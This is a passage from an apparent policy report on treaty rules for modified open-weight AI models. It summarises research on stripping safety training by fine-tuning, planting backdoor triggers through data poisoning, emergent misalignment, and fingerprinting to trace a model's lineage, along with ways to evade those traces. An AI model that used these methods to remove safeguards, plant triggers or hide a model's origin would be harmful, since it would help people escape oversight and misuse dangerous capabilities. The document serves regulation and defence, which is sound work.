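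The Qwen figures allow a second estimate. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after a new tool reduced the work to a single command. Recently about half of new uncensored repositories have used Chinese parent models, and Qwen accounts for some 80% of the Chinese total, so perhaps 130 of the 338 are Qwen models. People add about 5,900 Qwen derivatives of all kinds each month, so original stripped models make up about 2% of them, close to the first estimate.

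If an official needed half an hour to process a short form, 338 forms a month would take about 170 hours, roughly one full-time job. Processing every new Qwen derivative would take 18 officials, and Qwen is only one model family. But if each of the 338 declarations led to a full assessment at the $50,000 assumed earlier, the assessments would cost around $200 million a year. The declaration therefore has to be a short notice that lets the treaty body choose the few variants worth testing.

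The real number of forms would be lower, because the duty applies only when the parent is a declared model. About 41% of the uncensored repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, like the invented parent, takes 9.6×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A treaty that listed only models above that threshold would exclude all the models in this size range and probably most of the larger ones.

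Other gaps in the evidence push the estimate up. 10a Labs searched one site for models and had an AI model sort the results in a single pass, without measuring its accuracy. It didn't count uplift-tuned or backdoored variants, and no public count of either seems to exist. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions "numerous" open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, but gives no figure. If uplift-tuned variants were as common as stripped ones, the treaty body would need about two officials instead of one.

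A compressed copy of a stripped model should inherit that model's declaration. 10a Labs also found 8,164 such copies, over two for each original, and most of the people who compressed them hadn't removed the safeguards themselves. Requiring a form for each copy would more than triple the paperwork, and the treaty body would learn little from it. A tax-letter model built on a stripped variant should also inherit the variant's declaration, until its maker shows that it refuses dangerous requests again. Some of the model families that Laufer and colleagues mapped run to nearly 40 generations, so a rule based only on the latest change would soon miss hazards from earlier ones.

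### Intent and accident

Intent is often hard to prove, but how hard depends on which intent the treaty requires. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and judged that the rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. A rule that required proof of a harmful purpose would miss most of these cases. It is much easier to prove that someone removed the safeguards deliberately, since many makers advertise this in the model's name. OpenAI likewise says that it tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less. It would have to declare that model despite its defensive purpose, but could state the purpose on the form.

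Intent is harder to establish for uplift-tuned variants. A laboratory that trains a model on virology can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants better vaccines. The treaty could avoid arguments about intent by basing the requirement on the training data, but that would mean separating hazardous biology from the rest. A threshold based on the share of hazardous text wouldn't work well, because a modifier could dilute that text with other material. Ten million tokens on making viruses more transmissible could make up an entire small dataset, but they would be only 1% of a billion-token one. It would be better to count the tokens on listed topics, regardless of how much other text the dataset contains. Specialists would still disagree about borderline papers, and a very detailed list might help someone looking for dangerous research.

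An intent test also misses modifiers who weaken safeguards by accident, which can happen even with harmless training data. Adding an effects test would address this. Before sharing a variant of a declared model, the modifier would send it the 200 dangerous requests described earlier. If it answered a share of them more than, say, 10 percentage points higher than the parent did, it would need a declaration whatever the modifier had intended. At 500 tokens per answer and two operations per parameter per token, running the test on the invented parent model takes 4×10^16 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the compute used to remove its safeguards. A person or another model must also grade the answers.

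That test covers refusals. Detecting accidental gains in hazardous skill also requires a capability test, which costs more, and a treaty could require it only for variants trained on biology, chemistry or hacking. The word "knowingly" in Williams and colleagues' test can also cover a modifier who learns of a hazard only after release, since the modifier knows about it from then on. The treaty could set a deadline for declaring the variant, such as the two weeks that the EU allows for notifications.

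### Modifiers who won't file

Many of the people who make stripped models would probably ignore the duty to declare them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one such model. Laufer and colleagues found that variants tend to have looser licences than their parents, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, and documentation that is on average about half as long. People who drop licence conditions and write little documentation are unlikely to send a form to an international body.

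A treaty binds states, however, and a state could collect the information from the sites that host the models. One monthly list from Hugging Face could replace hundreds of forms. The site would need a way to find the hazardous variants, and because they are rare, a filter could flag more harmless models than hazardous ones. On an average day, 195 Qwen derivatives arrive, of which about four are stripped originals. A filter that caught all four but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would also flag about ten harmless models. A person would have to check the list before the state passed it on.

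A declaration also would not remove a model from circulation. Compressed copies sit in many accounts and on more than one site, so the model remains available after its original producer's page disappears. Three accounts made 52% of the copies on Hugging Face, so a government that wants to slow their spread could start with those accounts. The treaty body should keep the declarations confidential, because a public register of stripped frontier models would help people find them.

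### One declaration for a research programme

Safety researchers would file a disproportionate number of declarations, because they routinely make hazardous variants and would mostly obey the rule. Nobody seems to have counted how many they make, but a single study could produce hundreds. In a hypothetical study, a team that tries ten ways of removing safeguards on five declared models, with four sizes of dataset and three repeats of each, produces 600 variants. At two hours of paperwork each, the declarations would take 1,200 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Most of the variants would exist only for an afternoon. If the rule led such teams to avoid declared models, assessors would know less about how easily the safeguards can be removed.

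A treaty could let the team file a single declaration for the whole programme. The declaration would name the parent models, the kinds of change, the hazardous fields, the people with access and the place where the weights stay, and would set an end date. The team would log each variant and delete it after the tests. It would file a separate declaration only if it wanted to keep or share a variant, or if one turned out to be more capable than the programme had allowed for. This arrangement fits the position of Williams and colleagues, who would already accept confining a variant to a restricted environment as a way to limit its risk.

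A weapons laboratory could file the same form. A programme that measures how far fine-tuning can raise a model's skill in virology produces weights that a weapons programme would want, and inspectors can't easily confirm that a laboratory has deleted every copy. The parties could let inspectors visit at short notice, compare the laboratory's log with its computing records and rerun a sample of the tests. They could also treat the two kinds of research differently. Removing safeguards from models whose weights are already public adds little danger, since anyone can do the same, whereas research that uses unpublished data to raise a model's hazardous skills should probably need approval for each dataset.

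### Approving small changes in advance

Commercial developers have a related problem. OpenAI might update GPT-5.4-Cyber every few weeks, and each update would be a hazardous variant under the rule. A plan of routine updates, like the one the AI Act allows for systems that keep learning, would help them too. It might let the developer retrain the model on newly published software flaws, as long as only vetted customers could use the model and its scores on an agreed hacking test stayed below a set limit. An update within the plan would need one line in the file.

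Williams and colleagues borrow the idea of change control from medicines regulation, where a company can make minor changes after notifying the regulator but needs prior approval for major ones. They suggest that if AI models needed approval before release, major modifications might need a new approval. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues describe, a developer could list the small adjustments it expected to make during a monitored run, and inspectors could approve them together with the run.

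Advance approval could also spare ordinary modifiers the effects test. The treaty body could publish a list of changes that rarely affect safeguards, perhaps including some standard forms of quantisation, and exempt anyone who made only those changes. It would have to test combinations as well as single changes, since several approved changes together might weaken safeguards even if none does alone. It would also have to remove a change from the list if someone found a way to misuse it.

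Williams and colleagues would allow one larger exemption, for models whose original developer has shown that they can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Removing the safeguards from such a model would need no declaration. This would take many of the weaker parent models out of the system and leave the treaty body with those that might pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards.

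### The three variants under a hazard trigger

The student who strips the safeguards from the hypothetical parent model has to declare the variant, however little work it took. The form is short because the student can name the parent and describe the change but can't say much about how the parent works. If the student doesn't file but publishes the variant on a hosting site, the state may still learn of it from the site. The state probably wouldn't learn of a private copy.

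The uplift-tuned variant needs a declaration before training starts if the modifier chose the virology data for its content. This is the rule's clearest advantage over the compute thresholds, none of which the variant reaches. It is also better than waiting for the biology score, because the other parties learn of the plan before the weights exist. If the same gain were accidental, whether the variant needed a declaration would depend on the capability test.

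The rule formally covers the backdoored variant, but its maker would have the strongest reason not to declare it, and the effects test wouldn't find the trigger. Failing to declare it would still be a breach, so if a colleague reported the backdoor or an inspector came across the training data, the treaty body could act without first showing what the trigger was for. An honest laboratory that plants backdoors to study detection could show its programme declaration, so the authorities could tell its work from sabotage.

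## What small modifications have been shown to do

The choice between the four rules depends partly on how much a cheap modification can change a model. A compute threshold works best if small modifications are mostly harmless, while a hazard trigger justifies its paperwork only if some are harmful. Based on experiments since 2023, anyone who has the weights of a current open model can probably remove its safeguards for a modest sum. The evidence that cheap training can add a dangerous skill is much weaker.

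Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the parent model already had but was trained to withhold, or add one that the parent lacked. The family rule depends on this difference. If a variant's danger comes mostly from revealed abilities, assessors can measure it in advance by removing the parent's refusals themselves, but they can't measure an ability that a modifier will add next year with data they have never seen.

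A higher test score can reflect either removed refusals or new ability. Suppose a parent model scores 0 out of 100 on a biology test because it refuses every question. It scores 30 once someone removes its refusals, and 37 after further training on virology. The final variant scores 37 points higher than the released parent, but at most 7 of those points come from new ability. Assessors therefore need a score for the parent without its refusals before they can judge what a modifier has added.

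### Removing safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. At the time, Meta was publishing its Llama models and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent, and an effects test is meant to catch variants weakened by accident in this way.

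Newer open models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some malicious and some imitating innocent fine-tuning. For each model and method, they searched for the most harmful variant that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated the variant's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Each of the 21 models had at least one variant that scored above 0.74.

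The 10% limit matters because tampering can also damage a model. Without the limit, Hossain and colleagues produced variants that scored as very harmful on the 0-to-1 scale but may have lost the ability to give much practical help. This is another reason to measure ability alongside refusals.

Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained specifically to withstand attacks like these, and they failed too. Published claims of resistance are often too optimistic, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that Hossain and colleagues cite. Inventors of defences often report that they hold for thousands of training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. A treaty body should therefore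 run its own tests before it accepts that a parent's safeguards will survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make this harder.

The main TamperBench results cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, and further tests went up to 70 billion. An agreement would mostly list larger models. An April 2026 evaluation tested a model closer to that size, Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the evaluation showed that an expert could cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with about 10 hours' work and less than $500 of computing.

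That is up to 70 times the $7 assumed for the invented stripped variant, so the $7 estimate may be too low. The difference hardly matters under a compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $500 buys 250 hours, or about 9×10^20 FLOP on the chip estimate used earlier. This is about one-eleventh of the lowest threshold, Scher and colleagues' 10^22 FLOP.

### Knowledge the parent has and knowledge it lacks

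Safeguards are easy to remove partly because safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and developers find it hard to erase afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier group's description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. A little more training can therefore bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed.

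To test what happens when a model never had the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They measured the models' biology knowledge with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones.

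"Deep Ignorance" tested models whose pre-training data had been filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models whose defences were added after pre-training. Another experiment used fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it soon began answering biology questions again, while the filtered models didn't improve. Unrelated text can't teach a model virology, so the suppressed knowledge must still have been there.

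This is good evidence that revealing is much easier than adding, at least in small models, but it doesn't show that adding is hard in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, roughly what the invented stripped variant used. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't very much, and the invented uplift-tuned variant used over three times as many tokens. It isn't yet known how the resistance changes with a model's size.

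O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power for someone modifying a model. The relatively harmless material they used comes from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to obtain. If they are right, a rule based on training data would be closer to what limits the modifier than a compute threshold would.

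Filtering also has gaps, because a filtered model could still answer a question when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Further post-training could block this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may contribute little. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply. Filtering might therefore slow down someone making an uplift-tuned variant without making refusals any harder to remove.

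With models trained on genetic sequences, it is less clear whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or reveals what the model already has. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that fine-tuning on such sequences partly restored the worrying capabilities, and that coding assistants are reducing the expertise this work requires. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes evidence that harmful knowledge may persist in a model of this type despite the filtering. The model might have inferred some of it from related data. Fine-tuning would then partly reveal knowledge and partly add it, and assessors couldn't assume that a filtered parent has no harmful knowledge.

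### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained a version that almost never refused requests and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further for biology and hacking.

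OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. It had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It generally beat the other open models in the comparison by small margins, but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

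Tuning barely changed the hacking results. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

The paper's explanation supports the family view. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the released model had never refused those tests and rarely found anything useful online. On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A regulator who saw only those two scores would greatly overestimate what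 the training had added.

The assumed budget affects which rules would apply. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about 1.8×10^24 FLOP if the chips run at the speed assumed earlier. That is 18 times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training, and slightly more than a third of the compute used to train gpt-oss, so even the EU rule might apply. But someone who only removed the refusals and connected a browser would get much of the biology gain for far less money, without triggering either rule.

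OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model hadn't reached High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product shortly before release, though it used its best training methods and published the study's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised data, and they think further pre-training on biology might have added more. They also didn't tune the rival models, so they understated what someone could make from those.

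Even a very thorough test of this kind may not find a model's worst behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests can't generally rule out a harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. The gap between the two can be large when the test is undemanding. CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, describes all the figures from its test of 27 models as lower bounds, because the testers asked each question once and never followed up after a refusal. A treaty body that cleared a whole family of models on its worst-case score would need to leave a margin for behaviour the tests missed.

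Wallace and colleagues also warn about comparing each new model only with those already available. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, a series of them could reach the High level without any one standing out. A series of variants could do the same, so a treaty should judge each variant against a fixed level of danger as well as against the models already available.

### Stronger parents in 2026

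The gpt-oss study can't show what fine-tuning would do to a frontier model of 2026, because gpt-oss was too weak. No developer seems to have published a comparable study of a newer open-weight model. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 comes closest. The researchers found that its dual-use capabilities were similar to those of the closed models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. But they concentrated on removing refusals, so their results are little guide to how much skill a modifier could add.

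Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and launched in July 2026, with the full weights due later that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cybersecurity, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on recent software flaws. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the best closed models were still well ahead. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, so someone modifying the model might not need to remove them for that purpose.

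A small modification that exposes capabilities the parent model already has is more dangerous when the parent is more capable. When OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, the modified model was still below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

It is less clear whether adding capabilities has become easier. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so the same virology data might do more for a 2026 model than for gpt-oss. But a model that has already had extensive post-training may gain less from more of it. Wallace and colleagues partly explain their hacking results this way. Finding out would require running the experiment on a current model, ideally with data its developer didn't have.

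### Hidden triggers

Planting a backdoor takes very little data, and the amount doesn't seem to grow with the model's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed a few poisoned documents into their training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase, an effect chosen because it could be measured during pre-training. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

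Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when clean data grew a hundredfold. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely produced the harmful behavior.

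The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Training the invented parent on them would take 5×10^17 FLOP, which is a twelfth of what the invented backdoored variant used and 1/20,000 of the lowest compute threshold. A saboteur could also hide the documents in a large, legitimate run that its developer declares. Inspectors would struggle to find them even with all the training data, because only about one token in 48 million would be poisoned in a run as large as the invented parent's.

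The maker of a backdoored model may not know about the backdoor. Souly and colleagues consider attackers who alter public web pages that developers collect, or who infiltrate a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data, a route they say researchers have studied less. A hazard trigger based on the modifier's knowledge wouldn't cover a modifier who was the victim of such an attack. If the attacker had poisoned the parent's training data, variants could inherit the backdoor. A treaty should therefore let the discovery of a backdoor in a parent reopen the clearance of every model made from it.

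The number of variants that would inherit a backdoor is uncertain. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any could survive the full post-training of a commercial model, and earlier studies are inconclusive. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours, and their largest model had less than a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. A backdoor that made a model carry out a complicated task might need more examples.

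### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the modifier didn't mean to affect. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on questions about other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They varied the course of training, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. A modifier therefore probably can't avoid the side effect just by adjusting the training schedule.

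The effect may still be predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the untuned model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The tuned model tended to behave worse on closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ordering the questions from closest to farthest also ordered the answers from worst to best.

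A treaty body could run the parent model on the planned training data, pick the test questions closest to that data, and have the modifier test the variant on those first. But Li and colleagues found no general internal pattern of misalignment that carried over from one tuned model to another, so inspectors might need a different test for each variant.

Emergent misalignment is hard to classify as either revealing something in the parent or adding something to it, because the parent could presumably already produce harmful text and the training changed when the model does so. An assessor who removes the parent's refusals measures how much harm the model can do on request, but learns little about how a variant will treat a user who asked for nothing harmful. However, Li and colleagues used narrowly harmful datasets, so their results give no reason to expect emergent misalignment in a model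 tuned to write tax letters.

### The four rules applied to variants from these studies

In the table, each parent is assumed to have been a declared model. The table shows the stronger form of the family rule, in which assessors first test the worst version of the parent they can make.

| Variant | Family rule | Compute threshold | Behaviour or risk | Hazard trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 with most refusals removed | Covers it if assessors also removed the refusals | Misses it | Catches it if the tests count refusals | Catches it if the maker files or a hosting site reports it |
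| gpt-oss tuned for biology | Covers it if assessors had data as good as the modifier's | Catches it only if the modifier spends heavily | Catches it if the tests include biology | Catches it if the maker files |
| Filtered model supplied with the missing documents | Covers it if assessors also supplied documents | Misses it | Catches it if testers examine the whole product | Catches it only if the treaty counts documents as a change |
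| Narrowly tuned model that behaves badly elsewhere | Probably misses it | Misses it | Catches it if testers ask the right questions | Misses it unless the data is on the list or refusals fall |
| Model with a trigger from poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it, unless the run is large for other reasons | Misses it unless testers find the trigger | Misses it if the maker doesn't know |

The compute threshold does worst on this list, but it would still apply to a modifier who spent $1 million on biology. That modifier is also the most likely to add something the assessors hadn't found in the parent model. A behavioural rule could cover four of the five cases, but only if the testers had chosen the right questions.

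## Whether inspectors could tell a variant from its parent

All four rules depend on somebody noticing an undeclared variant and connecting it to the right parent. Its maker may not help. People who publish a model on Hugging Face can name the parent, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Inspectors therefore need evidence of a model's lineage (which model it came from) that doesn't depend on what the maker reports.

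### Matching files with a hash

The simplest check uses a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. When declaring the hypothetical parent model, its developer could give the treaty body the hash without handing over any weights. If an inspector later finds a file with the same hash, that file is an exact copy of the parent.

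But if someone changes a single weight out of 200 billion, about half of the 256 bits change, as many as would differ for an unrelated file. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether a model was derived from the parent. The tax-letter model, the backdoored variant and a rival's model trained from scratch would all fail to match. So would a copy of the parent in another file format, although it behaves identically.

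Two systems can have the same weights hash without being identical. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, so a hash of the weights would be the same for both. People also often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, which leaves the main file and its hash unchanged. To tell such systems apart, inspectors would need to hash everything each system loads, including its filters.

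Hashes are most useful for linking a test result to a specific file. Assessors can record the hash of the variant they examined, and inspectors can then check that the laboratory is running that variant. The same check would reveal if a backdoored copy had replaced the cleared parent. It would not show what the copy does, and no amount of testing can guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden trigger.

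### Comparing two sets of weights

To establish descent, researchers look for traces of the parent that survive further training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the random numbers that training starts from. A model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights, and the order of the units is arbitrary. If two models started from different random numbers, unit 1 of one resembles unit 1 of the other no more than it resembles any other unit. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so unit 1 of a variant still resembles unit 1 of its parent.

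The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every row of weights in one with every row in the other.
2. Find the pairing of units that gives the highest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using r = 1 − 6 × D / (h × (h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and D is the sum of the squared differences in position.
4. Calculate how often two independent models would score that high by chance (the p-value), and combine the p-values from all the layers.

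Suppose a layer has only four units. In a fine-tuned copy, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 1, 2, 3 and 4, so D is 0 and r is 1. In an unrelated model, they might pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2. The positions differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so D, the sum of the squared differences, is 10 and r is 1 − 60/60, or 0. With four units, an unrelated model would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. With 14,336 units, as in the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, that would never happen in practice.

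Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values. One variant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of what its ancestor Llama 2 had used. That is above the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a modifier as the provider of a new model, so inspectors could still show where the weights came from after a modifier had crossed it.

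The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data from different random starts. They ran four tests at four stages of training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. A value that low isn't surprising among 16 results, but a treaty body using the usual cut-off of 0.05 would have made a false accusation. Related models produce p-values so close to zero that the body could set a far lower cut-off and still detect almost all of them.

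Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that uses the two sets of weights attached to each unit, which have to move together when the units are shuffled. The test pairs the units of two models once by each set of weights and checks whether the pairings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a variant's 32 main blocks from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to save memory. Unlike the basic test's p-values, those from the second test have no mathematical guarantee, although they behaved as they should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

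Both tests need the full weights of both models, and neither can distinguish a parent and its variant from two variants of the same parent. They also classify a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student starts from its own random weights and learns from the teacher's answers. A laboratory could therefore evade a rule that relied on weight tests by distilling the declared parent into a new model, though this takes far more computing than a 13-minute fine-tune.

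### Cheaper weight tests and false accusations

Inspectors could sometimes identify a variant without copying the full weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with stored fingerprints (compact statistical summaries) of 37 well-known models. This takes about two minutes without specialised chips. The tool can distinguish an exact copy, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant and a merge of several models. It gave a compressed copy of a Mistral model a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. For one merged model, it estimated the proportions of the models in the mixture to within 0.011.

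In a test on real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with models that weren't the parent. With a sample this small, a true false-match rate of up to 2.8% is still plausible. If a treaty body compared 1,000 models with ten declared parents each, that rate would produce 280 false matches. The real rate may well be lower, because Bin Adil and Aamir chose difficult comparisons. They regard a false accusation as worse than a missed variant, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is only suggestive.

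In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. One statistic correlated at 0.927 between the two, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis soon went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. A similar dispute between two governments would be harder to contain. A treaty body that held fingerprints of every declared parent could at least repeat the test.

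Other researchers are less confident about existing methods. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from two different starting points trained on the same new text. Existing methods largely detected how similar the new text was to the original training data rather than which model came from which. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also reports that earlier approaches can fail in many lineage cases. Both papers propose replacements, so the researchers have a reason to stress the faults of older methods, but inspectors would be wise to use several tests. Bin Adil and Aamir combine four kinds of statistic for this reason. If the direct comparison shows little similarity but a statistic that resists disguise shows a lot, the mismatch suggests that someone tried to hide the model's origin.

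### Tracing a model whose refusals are gone

The most common dangerous variant is a model stripped of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use that same tendency to trace models. They give a model harmful and harmless requests, average its internal activity for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. They then measure how closely the directions of two models agree, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

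The method named the correct family for all 76 derived models that Xu and Sheng tried. Fine-tuned variants of seven parents scored between 0.68 and 0.93, and compressed variants scored at least 0.97. Two variants with broken safeguards scored only about 0.5, but unrelated models scored below 0.1. Inspectors could therefore infer from a middling score both where a model came from and that someone had tampered with its safeguards. However, two variants are too few to set a threshold, and a pruned model whose safeguards nobody had removed scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family.

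Xu and Sheng describe a distilled model as a member of the Llama family, and it scored between about 0.5 and 0.6 against most other members. It began as a Llama model, which its maker then trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The score links it to the Llama model whose weights it contains, not to the DeepSeek model.

### Comparing answers

Sometimes inspectors can only send questions to a model, as when a company offers it online but keeps the weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this case. They send a suspected variant and a candidate parent thousands of short, random prompts with no obvious continuation, and count how often both produce the same next token. They repeat the count with several control models, all definitely not the variant's parent, in place of the candidate. If the suspected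 variant agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it is derived from the candidate.

The number of prompts matters because some agreement is coincidence. Suppose a suspected variant agrees with the invented parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 42%. The 8-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors with 100 prompts, which could easily be chance, but about 6.2 with 3,000 prompts, which almost certainly isn't.

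Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived from the parent named, and they found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. They got similar results with 500 carefully chosen prompts. More prompts didn't always help, because a very sensitive test also flags unrelated models that resemble each other. The choice of controls matters even more. When they used only four random controls on the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the flags were correct.

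These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for inspectors. Most of the models in the larger collection were derived from others, so there were fewer chances for false alarms than in a search for rare variants. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the invented parent's size. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a government hiding a weapons model could train it to answer differently.

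Newer work tries to make such tests more selective. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that picks questions on which a parent's relatives respond alike and unrelated models don't. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes returning every model that is significantly similar, at a confidence level chosen beforehand, instead of only the best match. A treaty body that can't tell a parent from a sibling could then open an inquiry into the whole group without naming the wrong model.

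### Fingerprints that the developer plants in advance

A developer can also make a parent's variants easier to identify by training the parent, before releasing its weights, to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. If a suspected variant gives the same answer, it almost certainly came from that parent. To run this test, inspectors need only the prompt, the expected answer and a way to query the suspected variant.

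The evidence on how long such fingerprints last is mixed. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they remained effective after compression, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on two datasets. But when Xu and Sheng tried two older planting methods on 48 variants, they recovered the secret answer only 52% and 58% of the time, while three methods that used the weights identified every parent. Both teams were promoting their own methods. They also tested different fingerprints, so the results may both be right. A treaty body shouldn't take a missing fingerprint as proof that a model is unrelated.

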